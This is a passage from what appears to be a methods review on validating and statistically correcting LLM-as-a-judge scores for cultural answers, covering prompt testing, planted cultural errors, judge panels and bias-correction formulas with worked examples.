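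*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) measured such side effects, though in prompts for tasks other than judging. Commey added the same generic rules to the prompts of two small models from 2024. With the rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 22 of 30 data-extraction tests instead of 4. But when it had to answer questions from sources with citations, it passed only 9 of 30 tests instead of 26. Llama 3 did slightly better on those questions with the rules, passing 22 tests instead of 19.

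Many of the test cases came from templates, and Commey ran each only once, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to other models. Still, a drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance. An instruction to be strict about facts could similarly help CARE's judge with entity questions but make it penalise reasonable generalisations in answers about opinion. An average over all five categories could hide this difference.

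Giving a judge more information can also make its judgments worse. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek whether the facts behind a text were true, false or fictional, its scores rose by 0.15 points and its weighted κ fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Kimi's agreement hardly changed. In *JuICE*, definitions and examples of cultural errors helped the judge find more of these errors but also caused many false alarms.

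Researchers can automate the revision too. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods, including one in which a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one. The judge tries all twelve and the current prompt on a sample of rated texts, and the researchers keep whichever does best. Including the current prompt is sensible in case none of the new rubrics is better. But choosing the best of thirteen prompts on a small sample favours prompts that did well by chance, which makes a separate validation set even more important.

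### Adding example answers

Example answers in the prompt can show the judge what kinds of answers it will score. Jain and Chopra tested how many examples to include before using a judge to compare answers in different languages. They had Aya 32B, a multilingual model, answer ten questions in four languages, writing one answer for each quality level from 1 to 5. The judge, Command A, scored these 200 answers with zero, two, four or eight examples in the prompt. Its scores matched the intended levels best with eight.

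The examples were randomly chosen answers without scores, so they could show the judge the range of answers but not how people would rate them.

The experiment is weak evidence about agreement with human judgment, because no human rated the 200 answers. The standard was the quality level that Aya was instructed to produce, and its answers may not have matched that level. Native speakers might prefer an answer written for level 4 to one written for level 5. The instructions also described the worst answers as extremely brief and the best as thorough and richly detailed, so a judge could have done well just by rewarding length. Aya and Command A both come from Cohere and may reflect similar standards of quality.

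Jain and Chopra's questions were requests for general advice on matters such as sleep and investing, so it's unclear whether eight examples would help a judge assess answers about customs. If native speakers rated the same 200 answers and the version with eight examples also matched their ratings best, the case for using it would be much stronger.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used examples with human scores, drawn from 20 rated samples, and tested the judge on ten others. Average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. This is encouraging, but chance could easily produce such a gain. Scores could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a rise of 0.06 on ten samples amounts to roughly one half-point correction per criterion.

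Scored examples may work less well when people from different cultures disagree. In Lee and colleagues' study of images, examples rated by Americans moved the judges' ratings slightly further from American ratings, so researchers should test examples like any other revision. They should take examples only from the development set, because a judge can't be tested fairly on an answer whose human score is in its prompt.

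### Testing again after a change

Researchers should repeat the validation when they switch to a new judge model, even if it's a newer version of the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model, on three sets of pairwise comparisons and one set of single answers. On the comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

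Larger models weren't reliably better judges. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46 percent for the smallest of four Qwen3 models to 68 percent for the largest, but on PandaLM, a more general set of comparisons, it went from 78 to 77 percent. None of the ten judges in the study did best on all four datasets.

Researchers can reuse the human ratings when they change the judge, so repeating the test takes little extra work. But if they try many models and keep the one that agrees most with the ratings, they are again using the validation set for selection, and the measured agreement will be somewhat too high.

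A judge's agreement with human raters can also fall when the answers change, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Kleinkop and colleagues call this "judge drift" and studied it using human ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation in online shopping conversations. After they changed the mix of conversations, repeatedly revising the prompt could restore agreement, but the best method and the best time to revise both varied by setting. Their judge also received accurate human ratings for each conversation immediately, which real projects can rarely get.

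A judge of cultural answers could drift in this way as models make fewer factual mistakes and more of the remaining errors are thick ones. Having native speakers periodically rate a small sample of new answers would reveal the drift.

### Tests that need no new ratings

Some tests can reveal a bad judge prompt without any new human ratings. The simplest is to run the same prompt on the same answers several times. If the scores often change, small differences between models' scores may be random.

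The next test is to change the prompt's wording but keep its meaning. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does this with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, which should hardly affect a good judge's verdicts. The paper treats a complete rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. This makes sense because even a careful paraphrase can change what counts as a good answer.

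*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that some of the differences in a judge's scores between paraphrases come from its ordinary variation between runs. If a judge changes its score on 10 percent of answers when researchers repeat the same prompt, and on 25 percent when they paraphrase it, the extra 15 percentage points are a rough estimate of the effect of wording. This estimate can be misleading for a very erratic judge. If the judge already changes its score on 60 percent of answers when the prompt is repeated, a paraphrase can't make it much less consistent, so its sensitivity to wording will look small.

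Researchers can compare several paraphrases of a judge prompt to find any whose scores differ from the rest. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares five similarly worded prompts on the same answer and checks whether a prompt's score matches at least three of the five. A wording that often fails this test is risky, although the majority score isn't necessarily closer to human ratings.

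The order of the criteria can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this by moving each criterion to different places in the list and checking whether its score changes. It treats this as a separate problem from the order of the possible scores, so correcting one doesn't correct the other. CARE's prompt for entities and opinion has three criteria, so three versions are enough to put each criterion first, second and last once.

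Several changes may help a judge that fails these tests. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the score descriptions from highest to lowest, or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and including a reference answer that deserves full marks. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) instead turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusts the scores afterwards. With this method, GPT-4o mini was less sensitive to reworded or reordered rubrics than with methods that rely directly on the rubric's text.

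Researchers also need to check that a judge's score changes when it should, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass all of these stability tests. One way is to reverse a criterion, for example by rewarding an answer for omitting exceptions instead of including them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), such reversals should always have changed the judge's verdict on medical conversations, but they did so for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of Llama's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the judge seems to have relied heavily on its own standards for a good answer.

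### Planting one cultural error

A more direct way to test a judge on culture is to put a single mistake into a good answer. If an answer about gifts in China recommends tea, replacing "tea" with "a clock" creates a serious cultural error, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like a phrase for attending a dying relative. Replacing it with "fruit" is harmless. A good judge should lower its score for the clock but not for the fruit.

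The harmless edit is an important control. Without it, a judge that lowers its score for 35 of 50 answers with planted errors would seem to perform decently. If the judge also lowers its score for 30 of 50 answers with harmless edits, it is mostly reacting to the fact that something changed, or scoring inconsistently.

Language models can help write these tests. *ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked a model for believable errors that only someone with cultural knowledge would notice. The model had to change existing content instead of adding text, and keep the length, language and structure the same. Three people checked 80 of the results, and all three found a real cultural error in 93.8 percent of them.

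The model was worse at predicting whether people would consider an error major or minor. Annotators accepted its label for 38 of 40 errors it called major, but only 31 of 60 it called minor. Researchers can therefore use planted errors to test whether a judge's score falls, but native speakers should decide how large the drop should be.

When a judge has a reference answer, it's useful to plant two kinds of error in the answers it grades. Errors that contradict the reference test whether the judge compares the texts carefully. Errors about something the reference doesn't mention test the judge's own knowledge.

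### Panels of judges

If a single judge isn't good enough, researchers can combine several. A majority vote can correct individual errors, but only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors. φ is 0 when the errors are unrelated, so each judge counts as one vote, and 1 when all the judges err on exactly the same items, so the whole panel counts as one vote.

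Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

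The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8 percent). On two similar datasets, it was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and they were wrong on about 9 percent of those.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because Kohli used the same results to identify the best judge. The average member was right only 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. A panel is a reasonable choice when there are no human ratings to show which judge is best. Researchers with a good development set can probably do as well with one carefully chosen judge, at much lower cost.

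Taking several votes from the same judge helps even less. In the study by Yang, Hou and Yang, the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 percent of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Voting had little chance of helping that judge because it did worse than guessing. But repeated verdicts from the much better MiniMax models also had highly correlated errors, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71.

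Averaging scores also doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose native speakers give 9 points to a correct explanation of *laowai*, and three judges that misread the word as disrespectful give it 4, 5 and 6. Averaging evens out the differences between the judges, but the result is 5, still 4 points below the native speakers' score. Cultural questions carry this risk because models from different companies may learn the same misconception from similar texts.

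*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between judges was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. Averaging their scores can therefore remove more individual variation, but the average may still be far from what native speakers think. To check, researchers can subtract the human rating from each judge's score in the development set. If most judges err in the same direction on the same answers, adding more judges won't help much.

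### Judges trained on cultural errors

Researchers can also train a judge specifically for culture. Leiter and colleagues converted nine datasets, on subjects from everyday knowledge to etiquette, into about 39,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Nearly half contained no errors. The rest had either a wrong answer option from the original test, such as one naming Christmas as China's most important family holiday, or an error planted by a language model. They then trained Gemma 3 27B to report and explain cultural errors without a reference answer.

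On a test set in which half the examples contained errors, the trained judge correctly classified 80 percent of the examples as having an error or not. The same model without this training scored 66 percent, and the best of the other open models scored 68 percent. In a smaller comparison, the trained judge beat GPT-5 on six of the nine datasets.

Those figures come from the same kinds of data as the training set, so Leiter and colleagues trained nine more versions of the judge, each without one of the datasets, and tested each version on the dataset left out. These versions clearly beat all the open models on four datasets and were slightly ahead on two others. The version tested on recognising irony did no better than guessing. The training therefore carries over to similar questions about cultural knowledge, but not to every task that depends on culture.

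The balanced test set also makes the judge look more useful than it might be in practice. The judge found 72 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the correct examples. If half of all answers contain an error, about 85 percent of its flags are correct. If one in five contains an error, this falls to 58 percent.

Accuracy also overstated the judge's performance in *Beyond Words Alone* (2026), which trained a judge on human ratings of how well translations convey cultural meaning. When the scores were reduced to "effective" or "ineffective", the judge agreed with people on 82 percent of 1,160 translations, but κ was only 0.46 because chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement.

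A trained judge also adopts whatever its training data treats as correct. For survey questions, Leiter and colleagues treated the most common answer in a country as correct. In one example, a person from Malaysia answers "Not well at all", which counts as a cultural error because the most common answer there was "Not too well". The researchers acknowledge that this can bias the judge towards majority opinions. For CARE's opinion questions, such a judge might mark down an answer for describing a view that many people in the country hold.

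## Scores that run too high or too low, and how to correct them

Even with a carefully refined prompt, a judge can give answers higher or lower scores than human raters do. If the error is steady, researchers can measure it on a sample of rated answers and subtract it from the final result. But the error often differs between cultures and between models.

### Five African communities

*Toward Cultural Alignment* shows how much it can differ. Seven models wrote 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, about 40 for each of five African communities. Nineteen community members scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit, and five judges scored the same stories with the same rubric. In the table, an agreement of 1 would mean that all raters gave each story the same score.

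| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Human average | Judges' correlations with people | Judges' averages minus human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67–0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82–0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50–0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26–0.40 | −1 to +15 |
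| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39–0.51 | +36 to +45 |

The judges scored the Xichangana stories much higher than the human raters did. The human average fell in the rubric band for stories whose cultural details are present but generic or weakly integrated. Most judges' averages fell two bands higher, where most details fit the community. One rater noticed that the stories' Portuguese, though fluent, used verb forms typical of Brazil. Another objected to a hat worn in a hospital, which people there consider disrespectful.

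The same judges were too strict towards the Kikuyu stories. Both errors may have the same cause, because GPT-5.5 seems to have barely distinguished between better and worse sets of stories. Adding each published gap to the human average gives a GPT-5.5 average between 60 and 63 for every community's stories, while the human averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. Some of the differences between the human averages could also come from the raters, since each group scored only its own community's stories and a group of four may be harsh.

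The Xichangana raters agreed poorly with each other, but this hardly weakens the evidence that the judges were lenient. The raters' scores had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, so they mostly disagreed about small differences between stories they all considered weak. Even the smallest gap between a judge and the raters was eight times that standard deviation.

The amaXhosa results show the opposite problem. GPT-5.5's average matched the human average to the nearest point, but its correlation with the raters was only 0.28. No judge's correlation was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 40 stories, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to meet the corrected threshold, so the judges' scores may still have been related to people's. But a judge can match the human average and still rank stories poorly, and correcting its average won't fix the ranking.

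### Leniency towards superficial changes

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had seven small models adapt American maths problems for Indian readers, for example by replacing muffins with parathas. Five people from different parts of India rated 50 adaptations by each model from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance. Two small language models used as judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave every model a higher average than the human raters did, by 0.50 to 2.46 points.

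Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the judges gave too much credit for superficial changes. In one adaptation, Billy, who sells DVDs on Tuesday, becomes Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali, but nothing else in the problem relates to the festival. Too much credit for such changes would explain why the judges were most lenient towards the weakest model. People gave that model 0.75 points on average, and the Mistral judge gave it 3.21. The Mistral judge's averages for the seven models span only 0.18 points, while people's averages span 1.93.

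Researchers are unlikely to choose such small judges today, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current models. The direction also varies between studies. The judges in *The Culture Within* were too strict, while those in *Jury Duty* were generous, largely because they rarely used the bottom of the scale.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

When a judge only accepts or rejects answers, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, with human raters deciding which answers are good. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is then:

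judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the good answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the bad answers that it accepts by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

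For example, the table of labels from *The Culture Within* implies a sensitivity of 0.79 (49 of 62) and a specificity of 0.95 (41 of 43). If this judge accepts 70 percent of a new set of answers, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.74, or about 88 percent.

The same judge can underrate a good model and overrate a bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates true accuracy below 75 percent and understates it above. If one model gets 20 percent of answers right and another gets 90 percent right, this judge will accept 42 percent of the first model's answers and 84 percent of the second's. It ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 42.

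The corrected rate is uncertain because people rated only some of the answers. Its approximate variance is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the judge's rate, n is the number of answers it judged, θ is the corrected rate, se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. People accepted m₁ of the answers they rated and rejected m₀. With the 62 accepted and 43 rejected labels above and a very large n, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 88 percent runs from about 76 to 100 percent. Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because some labels concern the same response.

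With so few labels, it may be better not to use the judge. If people rated 105 answers chosen at random from the new set, the share they accepted would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Using the same 105 ratings to correct the judge's rate with this formula would give a margin of about 10 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes. None of the corrected rates was more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. The correction brought the average error close to zero, but the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge could do better than human labels alone.

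The formula also extends to scales with several categories. In a simulation by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge that avoided extreme ratings put 633 of 1,000 papers in the two middle categories, where only 550 belonged. The correction reduced the count to 544. But it requires an error rate for every combination of true and given score, or 90 separate rates on CARE's ten-point scale. Researchers would need to merge the scores into a few bands first.

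### Correcting numeric scores

For an average score there is a simpler method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge scores all the answers, and people rate a random sample. Researchers then add the average difference between the human and judge scores in the sample:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on rated answers

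If the judge is lenient, the second part is negative. The method doesn't depend on how the judge makes its errors, and a bad judge only makes the result less precise. When people rate separate answers from the same source, the variance is:

s_J²/N + s_D²/n

Here s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores on N answers, and s_D is the standard deviation of the difference between human and judge scores on n rated answers. N is usually large, so the second term matters most.

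Suppose a judge gives 2,000 new Xichangana stories an average score of 65, with a standard deviation of 10. Community members and the judge both score another 40 stories, chosen at random from the same source. The community members' scores average 24.5 and the judge's average 64.5. The community average is 40 points lower, so the corrected average for the 2,000 stories is 65 − 40 = 25.

The human scores have a standard deviation of 4.5, as in the real study, and their correlation with the judge's scores is 0.5. The variance of the difference between the two scores is therefore 10² + 4.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 4.5 = 75.25. The variance of the corrected average is 100/2,000 + 75.25/40 = 1.93, which gives a standard error of 1.39 and a 95 percent interval of 25 ± 2.7.

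| Method | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 65.0 | 64.6–65.4 |
| Judge with basic correction | 25.0 | 22.3–27.7 |
| Human ratings alone | 24.5 | 23.1–25.9 |
| Judge with tuned correction | 24.6 | 23.4–25.8 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and by far the most misleading, because it reflects only random variation between stories. The basic correction removes the 40-point error, but its estimate is less precise than one from the 40 human ratings alone, because the difference between human and judge scores varies more than the human scores do.

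*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

tuned average = human average on rated answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on rated answers)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.22, because the judge's scores predict the human ratings fairly poorly. The interval at that value is slightly narrower than the one from human ratings alone, so the 2,000 judge scores add very little to the 40 human ratings.

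A better judge reduces the need for human ratings much more. If the judge's scores vary as much as people's, then with CARE's correlation of 0.93 the basic correction would need only about one-seventh as many human ratings as an estimate without the judge.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for yes-or-no verdicts. It proves that with a random sample of rated answers and a very large dataset, even the basic numeric correction is more precise than the formula with sensitivity and specificity. The tuned version, with the best λ, is as precise as any such method can be, so it's the best default when the sample is random.

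### How many human ratings are enough

For numeric scores, a margin of error of h requires roughly (1.96 × s/h)² human ratings, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between human and judge scores. The table applies this formula to a ten-point scale and assumes the judge scores a very large number of answers. The last row is for human ratings without a judge.

| What varies | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 0.25 points | Margin of 0.1 points |
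|---|---|---|---|
| Human–judge difference, standard deviation 1 | 16 | 62 | 385 |
| Human–judge difference, standard deviation 2 | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| Human scores, standard deviation 3 | 139 | 554 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings. The smallest sample sizes are too low, because the standard deviation is uncertain with so few ratings. Researchers can rate a pilot sample of about 30 answers, estimate the standard deviation and then work out how many more ratings they need.

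These numbers also apply to only one average. Comparing two models takes more ratings, because each model needs its own correction. To confirm GPT-4o's lead of 0.12 points over Qwen2.5-72B on CARE's Chinese questions, the margin of error on the difference must be below 0.12. Even with a standard deviation of 1, this takes over 500 ratings per model if the errors are independent. CARE's test has only 150 questions per culture, so people might as well rate every answer.

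Yes-or-no verdicts often take more labels than one might expect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues say that about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide if a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 30 percent of answers. But this judge would accept 30 percent even if every answer were bad, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can only extend upwards. If it accepts 50 percent, an interval that narrow takes almost 900 labels by their variance formula, divided equally between good and bad answers.

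### When the error differs between groups

Using one correction for all cultures needs fewer ratings, but it can leave large errors for some cultures and increase them for others. GPT-5.5's gaps in the five African communities average +4 points. Subtracting 4 from all its scores would leave the Xichangana average 32 points too high and make the Kikuyu average 19 points too low instead of 15. Using one correction for all question categories can cause the same problem.

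It's even riskier to use one correction for several models, because subtracting the same number from all their scores doesn't change the differences between them. In *DIWALI*, the Llama judge's scores were 1.13 points too high on average. Subtracting that would give the weakest model 1.58 and the model that people liked best 2.06, a gap of less than half a point, whereas people gave them 0.75 and 2.68.

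With the formula for yes-or-no verdicts, a shared correction can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a very different impression:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95 percent interval |
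|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Same sensitivity and specificity for both models | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| Tuned numeric correction, separate for each model | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The shared correction nearly doubled the wrong model's apparent lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true difference. Separate corrections with the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only the tuned numeric correction put the right model ahead, but it greatly overstated the lead.

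The reason is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the correction. J was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's, and dividing by 0.18 makes an error more than five times as large.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check detects the problem in the biology case but can't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the same judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

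None of these questions concerned customs or opinions, but a judge that misses more thick errors than thin ones could have the same problem with answers about culture.

### When the rated sample isn't random

A judge's average error on a deliberately mixed sample may not apply to the answers that a model usually writes. Suppose a judge gives 90 percent of a model's answers a score of 7 or higher, and these scores are half a point too high. The remaining scores are one point too low. The average score over all the answers is then 0.35 points too high and should be lowered by that amount. But if people rate equal numbers of answers from each group, their ratings will average 0.25 points above the judge's, and a correction based on this sample would raise the score instead.

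Researchers can avoid this by choosing the sample according to the judge's score, which they know for every answer. They have to choose answers at random within each range of scores. They then calculate the average difference for each range and weight it by that range's share of all answers.

The formula that uses sensitivity and specificity is less affected by changes in the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose half of the rated answers are good, but 90 percent of the new ones are. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60 percent of the rated answers and 84 percent of the new ones. The basic numeric correction subtracts the 10-point excess found on the rated answers and gives 74 percent, while the other formula gives the correct 90 percent. This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also change, for example because the new answers are longer or their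 mistakes are harder to notice.

Some researchers also use earlier results to choose which items people rate next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most correction methods don't account for this, and develops one that does for rankings built from pairwise comparisons.

### When people dispute the ratings

All these corrections move the judge's result towards that of the human raters, so they can't help if the raters are wrong or unrepresentative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that people have settled any disagreements beforehand.

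A confidence interval usually doesn't reflect the choice of raters either. In *DIWALI*, five raters scored the best-liked model, and their averages ranged from 2.42 to 3.10. The Llama judge gave it 3.18, which is 0.76 points too high if the strictest rater is the standard, 0.08 if the most generous rater is, and 0.50 if the average of all five is. If we treat the five as a random sample of possible raters, the margin of error for their average is about 0.4 points, however many answers each of them rates.

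The same applies to the Xichangana example, where the 1.2-point margin accounts for the choice of stories but not of the four raters. If raters fall into groups with different norms, each group needs its own correction.

### Reporting corrected scores

According to Fiedler, researchers still commonly report a judge's raw scores without a correction or confidence intervals. He recommends that they state whether and how they corrected the scores, how many human labels they used, whether they used the same correction for different models, and what the confidence intervals cover. For yes-or-no verdicts, he recommends also reporting sensitivity, specificity and J. When J is low or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

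For numeric scores on a dataset like CARE, the equivalent is a table with a row for each model and culture. Each row would give the judge's raw average, the average difference between human and judge scores, the corrected average with its interval, and the number of answers and raters. Readers could then see whether a model's lead comes from the judge's scores or from the correction.
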